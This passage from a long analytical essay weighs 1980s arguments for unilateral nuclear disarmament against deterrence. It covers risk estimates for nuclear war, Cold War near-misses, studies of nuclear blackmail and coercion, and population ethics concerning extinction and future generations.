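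It also suggests that one state could reduce the risk without disarming. If one country moved its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and the other believed it had done so, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. If one country covertly took its forces off alert half the time, the median would fall to 0.7 per cent.

A third approach is to ask people for forecasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear risk and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these come to roughly 0.26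 and 0.05 per cent a year.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Over 30 years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war arising from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 0.6–14% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | Launch because of a false alarm | 0.9% | 24% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median if only crises are dangerous | Launch because of a false alarm | 0.3% | 9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 0.26% | 7% |
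| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The survey figures do not apply directly to the 1980s because they concern a world with nine nuclear powers, and respondents spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, only one of which was between Russia and NATO. If that rivalry accounted for a quarter of the experts' total, the risk from it would be a little under 2 per cent over thirty years. The Cold War confrontation may have been more dangerous than today's.

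Expert forecasts also have a mixed record. Williams and colleagues report that in a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, 79 security specialists gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which is unsurprising given a 20 per cent forecast. In a 1997 study, 11 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within fifty years at 29 per cent, and 23 non-experts put it at 30 per cent, so expertise seems to have made almost no difference to the estimates.

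Discussion does not reliably bring forecasts closer together either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters debated several threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

Hellman argues that even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred is useful. Such an estimate is enough to answer someone who thinks the danger negligible, because every yearly figure in the table is higher than one in 10,000, the break-even rate in Lackey's comparison with driving. But an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't settle his comparison of deterrence with disarmament. If the yearly risk is 0.05 per cent, his factor favours deterrence when the chance of attack within thirty years of disarming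 is above about 22 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, it favours disarming however likely the attack.

### What the peaceful end of the Cold War shows

The Cold War's end without a nuclear war is only weak evidence that Lackey and McMahan exaggerated the danger. With a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years was 67 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if the annual risk was 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 41 per cent after forty years without a nuclear war.

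The record is much stronger evidence against very high estimates than against low ones. Snow was plainly wrong to call war within ten years nearly certain. A risk of 5 per cent a year would have left only a 13 per cent chance of forty years without war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 are enough to statistically reject a yearly risk above about 8 per cent, but not one of 1 or 2 per cent.

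A judgement made in 1983 also has a shorter peaceful period to be checked against, because the Soviet Union collapsed eight years later. Even if the risk of war was 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long was 92 per cent. McMahan's forecast covered thirty years of continued confrontation, which did not happen, so it was never really tested.

Baum and colleagues also point out that if a large nuclear war had happened, many of the people now looking back would not exist, so the past will tend to look safer to survivors than it was. This bias matters most for a war that kills nearly everyone. A war that killed half the population of both superpowers would still have left billions of people to record it, so its absence is still some evidence that the risk was not enormous.

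The peaceful outcome is even weaker evidence about which policy was better. The United States never disarmed while the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so there is no corresponding historical figure for attacks after disarmament. A policy can also be a bad gamble and still turn out well, just as most people who play one round of Russian roulette survive.

### Two near-misses

Near-misses might be better evidence of how likely nuclear war was than the absence of war. During the Cuban crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account that Baum and colleagues cite, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing.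 The accounts therefore differ on how close the submarine came to firing, which one would need to know to estimate how close the incident came to war.

The second case is from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, treated it as a false alarm. Weiner thinks another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting the attack to his commander. That claim seems too strong, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to launch. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equivalent to the second American conference, one stage below the point at which leaders consider a response. Still, the false alarm happened at a time of high tension, when officers and leaders are more likely to believe a warning.

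The early steps towards war occurred in both incidents, which makes a yearly risk of one in a million hard to believe. Someone stopped the process each time, and it is unclear whether to credit luck or reasonably reliable checks. Historians and analysts still disagree about how close such incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues contrast a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others, which finds that many came quite close, with a 2017 study by Bruno Tertrais, which finds that none did.

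Bunn reports that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at one in three. As a rough guide, one such crisis in forty years would add an average of about 0.8 per cent a year to the risk of some nuclear use. Nye points out that Kennedy did not necessarily mean unlimited war. If, as Hellman assumed, first use had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of escalating to full-scale war, the crisis would add between 0.08 and 0.4 per cent a year to the risk of full-scale war, a range that again includes 0.23 per cent.

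If the United States had already disarmed, Petrov's system would have had no American missiles to report, so that danger would have disappeared. A submarine commander under attack from conventional depth charges could still have fired a nuclear torpedo, but the damage would have been limited because the United States could not have answered with nuclear weapons. Both benefits depend on Soviet leaders not deliberately using their new advantage.

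## Attack, blackmail and domination after disarming

Soviet leaders facing a disarmed United States could have attacked it, used nuclear threats to control it, or left it alone. McMahan thinks the most plausible motive for a strike would have been coercion, and he considers it too cynical to suppose that Soviet leaders would have attacked out of malice.

The chances of a one-sided attack in Lackey's comparison and of Soviet domination in McMahan's both depend largely on how an attempt at blackmail would go. McMahan points out that if Soviet policy was mainly defensive, disarming would not make blackmail much more likely, but he does not rely on this. He assumes that the usual charges of Soviet aggression have some truth in them.

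### How blackmail would work

Blackmail leads to domination only if the victim believes the threat, the blackmailer demands something the victim can give, the victim complies, and the blackmailer keeps control afterwards.

Disarming makes the threat easier to believe, because the blackmailer no longer risks nuclear retaliation by the victim. A strike would still harm the attacker. In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) mention economic sanctions, isolation, the spread of nuclear weapons and new alliances against the attacker, and add that a state making such demands seldom has enough at stake to accept these consequences. Their point is less reassuring here, since control of the United States would have been a far greater gain than the disputed territories and hostages in most of their cases.

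A strong conventional defence could make a nuclear threat more credible. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that a victim may doubt a nuclear threat if the blackmailer could easily get what it wants with conventional forces. The Soviet Union could not have conquered the United States that way. McMahan's non-nuclear defence would rule out invasion, but it would also leave nuclear threats as Moscow's only way to get what it wanted.

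Whether blackmail works also depends on the size of the demand. A government might give up a base or abandon an ally to save a city, but it would have less reason to surrender altogether, especially if it expected further demands. A blackmailer could therefore ask for small things one at a time. Each concession might seem better than losing a city, but together they could amount to domination.

If the victim refuses, the blackmailer has to carry out the threat or back down. Refusal therefore makes domination less likely but can make a nuclear strike more likely. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a thirty-year period. In this example, the Soviet Union carries out a quarter of the threats that the victim rejects, the victim gives in after 80 per cent of those strikes, and Soviet control lasts in half of the cases where the victim gives in.

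| | Weak resolve | Strong resolve | Strong resolve that also discourages attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that the victim gives in to the threat alone | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Resulting chance of a nuclear strike | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| Resulting chance of lasting domination | 7.8% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

If the victim is more determined to resist, the chance of domination falls by nearly half but the chance of a strike rises by half, unless that determination also deters the blackmailer from trying. Someone who counts only deaths could therefore disagree with someone who mainly fears domination about whether the victim should resist.

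The same figures can support or undermine disarming, depending on how much it reduces the risk of two-sided war. With Lackey's factor of fifteen, a 4.5 per cent chance of attack is acceptable if disarming lowers the chance of two-sided war by more than 0.3 percentage points. McMahan's test is harder to pass. If disarming cut the chance of war by 7 points, a rise of 7.8 points in the chance of domination would not be significantly greater, so his argument would hold. It would fail if disarming cut the chance of war by only 1.5 points, because the rise would then be about five times as large as the cut.

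### McMahan and Kavka on coercion

McMahan discussed blackmail at more length in "Nuclear Blackmail", published in *Dangers of Deterrence* in 1983. His later paper gives three reasons why Soviet leaders might not attempt it even without fear of retaliation. First, nuclear threats or strikes would almost certainly lead the United States to start rebuilding its arsenal. Second, the Soviet Union could not subdue the whole world at once, so other countries able to build nuclear weapons might do so and aim them at Moscow. Third, even if the United States gave in, the Soviet Union would have to control a large country whose people were remarkably united in their hostility to Soviet communism. McMahan thinks this last problem would be insurmountable.

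The prospect of American rearmament would protect better against long-term domination than against a sudden demand. A blackmailer could set a deadline of a few days, too short to rebuild an arsenal, and could demand control of the plants needed to build one. But Soviet leaders would then have to inspect and guard those plants for decades in a country full of people who wanted the weapons back.

How hard it would have been to govern Americans depends on the kind of domination. The Soviet Union probably lacked the means to occupy the United States, but it might have settled for an American government that ran its own affairs and deferred to Soviet wishes abroad. This would have been much easier to sustain than an occupation, and less bad for Americans. McMahan's third reason is therefore strongest against the worst kinds of domination.

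McMahan accepts that disarming would "undoubtedly" make blackmail and domination more likely, but calls the size of the increase a matter of speculation. He finds it hard to believe that the increase would be significantly larger than the fall in the chance of nuclear war, largely because he thought war under deterrence was fairly likely.

Kavka starts from a less hopeful assumption. The essay that opens his 1987 book describes a superpower that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable means of preventing nuclear attack, or blackmail leading to world domination. He stipulates this as an example, so it isn't evidence about Soviet intentions. But reliability is a real weakness in McMahan's case. Fear of American rearmament and of other countries' reactions might restrain a cautious Soviet government for years, then fail to restrain a reckless one, or one that believed it was about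 to lose control of Eastern Europe.

According to McMahan, Kavka's defence of deterrence assumes that domination after disarming would be more likely than nuclear war under deterrence. McMahan thinks this is open to doubt but says his own argument is compatible with it. If the chance of domination after disarming is 7.8 per cent, as in the first column of the table, and the chance of war under deterrence is 6 per cent, Kavka's assumption is correct, but McMahan could still favour disarming. This is because he allows the risk of domination, the lesser evil, to rise somewhat more than the risk of war falls. McMahan concedes in a note that it might be rational to prefer deterrence if domination were almost certain.

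Some defenders of deterrence believed that even a fully armed United States could be coerced. McMahan cites the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who argued that apparently small weaknesses in the American position might allow the Soviet Union to force a surrender. Anyone who believed this would expect a disarmed country to give in quickly. But the same belief implies that deterrence would also leave some risk of domination, so only the difference in that risk between the two policies should count against disarming.

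The obstacles McMahan relies on also create a risk. If the United States rearmed in a crisis, the danger of two-sided war would return, probably when both governments were frightened and the new American weapons were few and vulnerable. With Lackey's factor, each percentage point of remaining war risk lowers the acceptable chance of attack by fifteen points.

Nuclear weapons in other countries would have a similar effect. McMahan expects American disarmament to discourage their spread, yet he also counts on other countries to arm themselves if the Soviet Union tries blackmail. Both could happen if those countries armed only after such an attempt. But West Germany and Japan would have lost American nuclear protection as soon as the United States disarmed, and might not have waited. Their weapons would make blackmail less attractive to Moscow but would also create new ways for a nuclear war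 to begin.

### Conventional war after disarming

McMahan thinks the strongest challenge to his claim about the other effects of disarming is that disarming would make conventional war much more likely. He does not expect a conventional attack on the United States itself, but disarming would remove the fear of escalation that helped deter an invasion of Western Europe.

McMahan replies that the prospect of American rearmament would still have some deterrent effect, but he relies more on what he calls gain denial, preventing an attack by making sure it would fail. This threat is more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation because defending territory does not carry the same risks. The European members of NATO alone had a substantially larger combined economic output than the Soviet Union and its allies, so he has no doubt that, with American help, these NATO countries could build conventional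 forces strong enough to defeat an invasion. He also denies that battlefield nuclear weapons would give the invader a decisive advantage.

Many of McMahan's opponents argued that deterring a modern conventional war was nearly as important as deterring a nuclear war, because it would be only slightly less terrible. His last reply is that if conventional war would be so destructive, the fear of it should deter an attacker almost as well as the fear of nuclear war.

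The comparison of economies shows that NATO could have afforded the conventional forces, but Lackey worried that its voters might not have been willing to pay for them. If the United States scrapped its nuclear weapons before those forces were ready, the Soviet Union would have several years in which an invasion looked unusually promising. That is a reason to build the conventional forces first, which would make disarming slower and more expensive than the simple comparison with deterrence suggests.

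The reply about destructiveness is less convincing. Nye's comparison of nuclear weapons to a crystal ball assumes that leaders foresee the results of nuclear war much more clearly than those of conventional war. A government that expects to win a conventional war in two weeks will not be deterred by the thought of a long and ruinous one, even if the war turns out that way.

### What studies of coercive threats found

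Political scientists have since tested whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a list of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to back a demand for a change in the status quo. Because some threats were joint, the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

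Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20 per cent of cases and other challengers in 32 per cent. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, the success rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. After allowing for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and several other influences, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that nuclear challengers succeeded against 24 per cent of targets without nuclear weapons, and other challengers against 40 per cent. They also checked whether nuclear states made demands that targets were more likely to resist. About half of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues over which states usually fight hardest, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands.

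These results count against the idea that a nuclear monopoly automatically makes other states obey, and so give McMahan some support. But equal success rates would not prove that nuclear weapons give no leverage. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If half of each group's demands succeed, their success rates are equal, but the strong states get three times as much. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley also points out that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

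Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2013. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to prevail. His explanation is that the state with less to lose in a nuclear war will accept a greater risk of one. Kroenig calls the finding strong on Duck of Minerva and says it also holds in a sample of all states. Beardsley and Victor Asal had earlier studied 36 crises involving at least one nuclear state. They found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

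The disagreement is partly about what to count. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal used a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85 per cent of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. For example, it records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviet Union denounced the operation, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum and had to be driven out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list seems the better guide to whether threats work.

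Few of the cases in either set involve a nuclear threat, the kind that would matter after disarming. Downes and Glaser found one, explicit or implied, in only six of the 50 cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data that involved a nuclear-armed challenger, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases. They also made their own list of nuclear threats that states have used since 1945 to back a demand for change. They found ten and judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

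Three out of ten is too small a sample to give a useful probability, and most of the targets had nuclear weapons or allies who did. Japan in 1945 had neither. After bombing Hiroshima, President Truman threatened to keep destroying Japanese cities until Japan surrendered, which it did nine days after the first bomb. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the day of the second one. Japan was also losing a war that had lasted more than three years. Still, Japan's complete surrender is the closest precedent for nuclear coercion of a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Americans then occupied Japan for almost seven years without serious resistance. This is some evidence that lasting control is possible, although the Americans had the emperor's cooperation and had already destroyed much of Japan's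 ability to fight.

China in 1969 is an intermediate case. It had a small arsenal, which Soviet leaders believed they could destroy in a first strike. After border clashes, the Soviet Union asked foreign governments how they would react if it attacked Chinese nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders feared an imminent attack and agreed to resume border talks, but made no concessions. The Soviet Union thus won a limited demand but gained no lasting control over China. The case also shows that a nuclear power may at least consider attacking a rival's facilities while the rival's arsenal is small, which is a worrying precedent for the United States if it disarmed and later tried to rearm.

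Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, review some of the same crises for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. They argue against Kroenig that the size of an arsenal matters little once the other side can retaliate. Their main evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, yet President Kennedy said afterwards that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent" to him. He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, so the public mistook a compromise for a Soviet surrender.

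This is good evidence that superiority gives limited leverage over a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a disarmed rival can't. Kennedy was afraid of losing American cities, whereas a Soviet leader threatening a disarmed United States would not have feared losing Soviet ones. Preble and Ruiz say that deterrence requires a force able to survive an attack and retaliate. Their argument supports minimum deterrence over the large arsenals of the 1980s, but it doesn't support giving up the last few submarines. They also cite Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures of 16 and 33 per cent, but wrongly describe the second as the success rate of states without nuclear weapons. It covers every case without a nuclear monopoly, including threats between nuclear powers.

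Sechser and Fuhrmann allow for exceptions to their theory, in a passage that Downes and Glaser quote. Nuclear weapons could give a state leverage if its conventional forces were too weak for its aims, if the stakes were exceedingly high, or if using the weapons had much milder consequences for the state. Sechser and Fuhrmann consider these conditions very rare, but an attempt to dominate a disarmed but conventionally strong United States might well have met all three. The low success rates they report are therefore much weaker evidence against the success of such an attempt than against the success of ordinary Soviet demands.

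The records may also miss concessions made before anyone demanded them. A disarmed government might have dropped an ally or avoided a dispute because it expected a threat. Downes and Glaser think such concessions would be large enough to notice, and they know of none. They think this is partly because a target usually does better to wait until the threat is made. It seems right that a single large concession would be noticed, but years of small ones seem easier to miss.

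### The American monopoly, South Africa and Ukraine

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear-armed states include no American threat before 1961. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly, and it tested its own bomb in 1949 without being attacked.

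The small size of the American arsenal limits the comparison with a disarmed United States. The United States had no more than fifty bombs in 1948, while the Soviet Union of the 1980s had many thousands of warheads and missiles that could deliver them within half an hour. The Red Army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in reply to an American attack, whereas the United States could not have seized anything as valuable near the Soviet border. American restraint might also have reflected the politics of a democracy tired of war, and it would be rash to assume that every Soviet government over thirty years would show the same restraint.

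South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It dismantled its six completed bombs around 1990, and nobody used nuclear blackmail against it afterwards. But it had no nuclear-armed enemy with an interest in controlling it, and the Cold War conflicts on its borders were ending. Its example shows that disarming can be safe for a country in that position, which nobody in the 1980s dispute denied.

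South Africa's record as a nuclear power is sometimes more useful to McMahan's side, but it provides little evidence of what an explicit nuclear threat would have achieved. In the 1980s South Africa made six threats against five neighbouring countries, demanding that they stop supporting the African National Congress, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count all six as failures. However, South Africa kept its bombs secret until 1993. Its neighbours may have suspected that it had them, but it never used them openly to support its demands.

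Ukraine is a more troubling case. When the Soviet Union broke up, many of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, which agreed in 1994 to give them up in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full operational control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have given it a working deterrent, and trying to gain control could have provoked a crisis in the 1990s. Even so, Russia's attacks support the fear of conventional war after disarming more than the fear of blackmail.

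The invasion also bears on McMahan's hopes for gain denial. Downes and Glaser say that both Putin and Western leaders expected a quick, easy Russian victory. A defence can deter an attack only if the attacker recognises how strong it is, and Ukraine's turned out to be much stronger than Russia believed. On the other hand, Ukraine did not surrender when Putin made nuclear threats, so a country without nuclear weapons can resist coercion by a nuclear power even while being invaded. But Ukraine had Western arms and money, and Russia had to consider how Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters would respond to a nuclear strike. A disarmed United States would have had much stronger conventional forces than Ukraine, but its only nuclear-armed allies would have been Britain and France.

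## How bad each outcome would be, and the place of future generations

To choose between the policies, we must decide how bad nuclear war and Soviet domination would each be, even if we know exactly how disarming would change their chances. Lackey avoids most of this problem by counting deaths. McMahan compares the two outcomes directly and concludes that nuclear war would be far worse, mainly because it might prevent future generations from being born.

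The slogan "better red than dead" also compares Soviet domination with nuclear destruction, but McMahan thinks it is too narrow. It might mean only that the speaker would find life under Soviet rule worth living. On a more generous reading, it might mean that the whole country would be better off dominated than destroyed. Even that reading leaves out Soviet citizens, people in neutral countries and everyone who would live later.

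### McMahan's argument

His argument has seven numbered steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) where future generations are concerned, (b) for people in the United States and the allied countries that the war would reach, and (c) for people everywhere else, including the Soviet Union.
2. Preventing nuclear war therefore matters considerably more than preventing Soviet domination.
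3. The present policy will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within about thirty years.
4. Non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely, but the rise would not be significantly greater than the fall.
5. The other bad effects of the change, together with the added risk of domination, would not outweigh the lower risk of war.
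6. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even at the price of making a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and other bad effects do not tip the balance.
7. Non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the present policy.

McMahan does not write this as a formula. In terms of expected value, and leaving aside the other effects in step 5, disarming is better if:

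fall in chance of war × badness of war > rise in chance of domination × badness of domination

Suppose disarming cuts the chance of war by 4 percentage points. If war is five times as bad as domination, disarming is better as long as the chance of domination rises by less than 20 points. If the two are equally bad, the limit is 4 points.

When war is many times worse than domination, the formula supports disarming in some cases where step 6 does not. In the blackmail example that failed McMahan's test, disarming raised the chance of domination by 7.8 percentage points and lowered the chance of war by only 1.5. By the formula, disarming is still better there if war is more than 5.2 times as bad as domination. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much worse war would be, and McMahan gives no figure for this.

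### War and domination for people already alive

McMahan expects a two-sided war to kill most people in the United States and allied countries. He thinks most of them would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people in the Soviet bloc apparently did, so war would be worse for them. Some people would rather die than live under Soviet rule, but he argues that they could still choose death under it, whereas war would kill people who wanted to live.

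That seems right about each person's own life. But many people who said they would rather be dead than red presumably also cared about what kind of country they left to their children, and the freedom to die does not let them leave the kind they wanted.

A war would probably not preserve that country either. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard, who argued that any American government after a nuclear war would have to be authoritarian. The survivors would find the differences between the West and the Soviet Union almost insignificant compared with the difference between life before and after the war.

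McMahan thinks that in neutral countries, even limited fallout and economic collapse would probably lead to governments as repressive as those of the Soviet bloc. But Soviet supremacy might change little for many of the world's people. He asks whether one would rather be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the US-backed Shah.

The comparison with Poland depends on the Soviet Union staying as it was in the 1980s. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post on Econlib (2005), points out that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. Someone who feared that an unchallenged Soviet Union would return to Stalin's methods should rate domination as much worse than McMahan does. If war were only twice as bad as domination, a 4-point cut in the chance of war would justify at most an 8-point rise in the chance of domination. Any coercive strikes that accompanied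 domination would further narrow the gap between the two outcomes.

### People who would never exist

Concern for future generations might seem to favour deterrence. McMahan quotes the commentator David Watt, who wrote in 1983 that if the risks of deterrence are worth taking for ourselves, we need not hesitate to take them for our descendants. The reasoning would be that people who never exist lose nothing, while people born under Soviet rule would lose their freedom.

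McMahan's reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who pointed out that large changes in policy affect who is born. If the Soviet Union dominated the world, different couples would meet, and even the same couples would conceive at different times and so have different children. Eventually, everyone alive would owe their existence to Soviet domination. If their lives were worth living, they could not say it had made them worse off.

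The reason to spare distant generations from Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning it concerns how good the future is, not whether particular people do better or worse. McMahan thinks that if future people's lives would be worth living, their existence must matter more, impersonally, than their freedom from Soviet domination.

Parfit's point answers Watt, but McMahan also needs a reason to want future people to exist at all. Someone could hold that whoever exists in the future should live well and still see nothing bad in a future without people.

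He says that living people depend on their successors to finish what they have started, and that much of what they do would lose its meaning if they knew they were the last generation. But that is a harm to the living, which premises 1b and 1c already count. He also suggests that the continued development of human culture is valuable in itself.

McMahan's main argument begins with the claim, which few people dispute, that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create someone whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life at all. He thinks the best explanation is that doing so harms that person. But if creating someone with a miserable life harms them, creating someone with a good life must benefit them. We have a moral reason to benefit people, so we have a moral reason to create people with good lives.

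This conflicts with a common view that McMahan named "the Asymmetry" in 1981, as *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* notes. On this view, we have a strong reason not to create a life that would be miserable, but no reason to create a life just because it would be good.

One defence of the Asymmetry is that we have a reason not to harm people but no reason to benefit them. McMahan replies that it would then be acceptable to let people's happiness decline dramatically, even if we could prevent this with almost no sacrifice, as long as nobody suffered. Another defence is that people are not responsible for what they merely fail to do. But then, apart from promises and similar obligations, it could never be wrong to let someone come to harm.

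McMahan takes more seriously a principle he calls the Complainant Requirement, under which an act can be wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone who exists at some time. A miserable child has a complaint about being born, but if a happy child is never born, no one exists to have a complaint.

He rejects the requirement because of an example from Parfit. A society can choose a short-term policy that slightly benefits the living but leads to a much lower quality of life in the distant future, or a long-term policy that keeps it high. Different people will be born under each policy. Those born after the short-term policy have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed, so none of them can complain. Yet the short-term policy seems clearly wrong.

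The example is a good objection to the Complainant Requirement, but it proves less than McMahan needs. Both policies lead to a future with people in it, so the example shows only that it matters how well off those people are. Someone can accept that and still deny that a populated future is better than an empty one. McMahan reaches his conclusion because he finds no acceptable way to resist it.

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, the philosopher Melinda Roberts (2025) agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a good life benefits the person who has it. But she suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's loss counts because the child exists and suffers. Never being born is a loss for a child who would have been happy, but it doesn't count because the child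 never exists in that outcome.

A case devised by the philosopher Jonathan Glover shows the disagreement most clearly. In it, everyone alive takes a pill that makes them as happy as possible but infertile, so humanity ends with them. McMahan thinks this would make things worse, even though it is better for everyone who ever lives. Roberts thinks extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse.

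On her view, people can compare their lives with any available alternative, so the short-term policy can be wrong if some option besides the two policies would have given the same people better lives. If there is no such option, her view seems to have the same problem as the Complainant Requirement.

Roberts's view would remove the extra weight that McMahan gives to people who would never be born. Nuclear war would still be unacceptable, because it would kill enormous numbers of existing people and leave the survivors and their descendants in a ruined world. But the case for disarming would then have to rely on how war and domination compare for people who do or will exist, for whom the gap is smaller.

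McMahan has since refined his view without abandoning it. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, he allows that harming people may matter more than benefiting them, but argues that this still leaves some reason to create good lives. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), he calls being created a "noncomparative" benefit, which is good for the person without being better for them than never existing. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024), he repeats that the reason to create a well-off person is weaker than the reason not to create an equally badly-off one.

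Roberts says he now regards human extinction as the worst outcome that is practically possible. This is consistent with his more modest claim about individual lives, because extinction would prevent so many of them.

### Numbers of people and quality of life

If extinction were bad only because it prevented good lives, failing to settle a second planet with as many people as the Earth would be just as bad. McMahan raises this problem himself and agrees that extinction seems far worse. He argues that extinction would also end human culture and take much of the meaning from the last generation's lives. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes much of the difference depend on the value of culture, which he defends only briefly.

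His view also may lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If every extra life worth living makes the world better, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population whose lives are excellent.

McMahan replies that quality of life and the number of lives are separate values, and that quality matters more. As quality falls, it takes more and more additional lives to make up for a further decline, and below a certain level no number is enough. A world below that level, however many people it contains, therefore cannot be better than one where people live very well.

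This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it makes the formula harder to use. McMahan says there is no objectively correct rate at which to trade quality of life against the number of people. If he is right, there is no exact figure for how much worse extinction would be than a future in which people live less well under Soviet rule. He can still say that extinction would be much worse, as long as life under Soviet rule would not be too bad.

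### How much a small chance of extinction matters

McMahan concedes that most scientists thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. He says his argument does not depend on extinction, because a large war would still greatly reduce the number of future people and their quality of life. In a note added later, he reports that scientists had come to think extinction much more likely because of nuclear winter.

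In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007), the political scientist Matthew Rendall reports that later, less alarming research from the 1990s suggested even a catastrophic war would probably not kill everyone. He thinks it could still poison the environment for thousands of years.

Even a small chance of extinction can greatly affect the calculation. Suppose domination has a badness of 1, a nuclear war that humanity survives 5, and extinction 1,000. The table shows the largest rise in the chance of domination that a 4-percentage-point cut in the chance of war would justify.

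| Chance that a war causes extinction | Average badness of war | Largest acceptable rise in chance of domination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 points |
| 0.1% | 6 | 24 points |
| 1% | 15 | 60 points |
| 5% | 55 | any rise |

A badness of 1,000 may be far too low for someone who counts every future life. Rendall quotes an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco that if humanity survives for another 10 million years, about a quadrillion people will have lived. That is roughly 200,000 times the population of the mid-1980s. If extinction were only 20,000 times as bad as domination, a one in 1,000 chance that war would cause extinction would justify disarming in this example, even if Soviet domination were practically certain to follow.

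At that point the result depends on the chance of extinction, which nobody can estimate with confidence, and hardly at all on what the two sides argued about, such as Soviet intentions or the chances of resisting blackmail. McMahan does not go so far, since he concedes that deterrence might be rational if domination were almost certain. Roberts has a related worry about McMahan's recent view, which is that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, it may be necessary to prevent it even when survival makes life much worse for many people.

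### Whether Soviet domination would have ended

McMahan's comparison rests on the assumption that Soviet rule would eventually end, whereas extinction is permanent. The Soviet Communist Party did lose power in 1991, only a few years after he wrote. But the Soviet Union had powerful rivals, which it would not have had if it had dominated the world.

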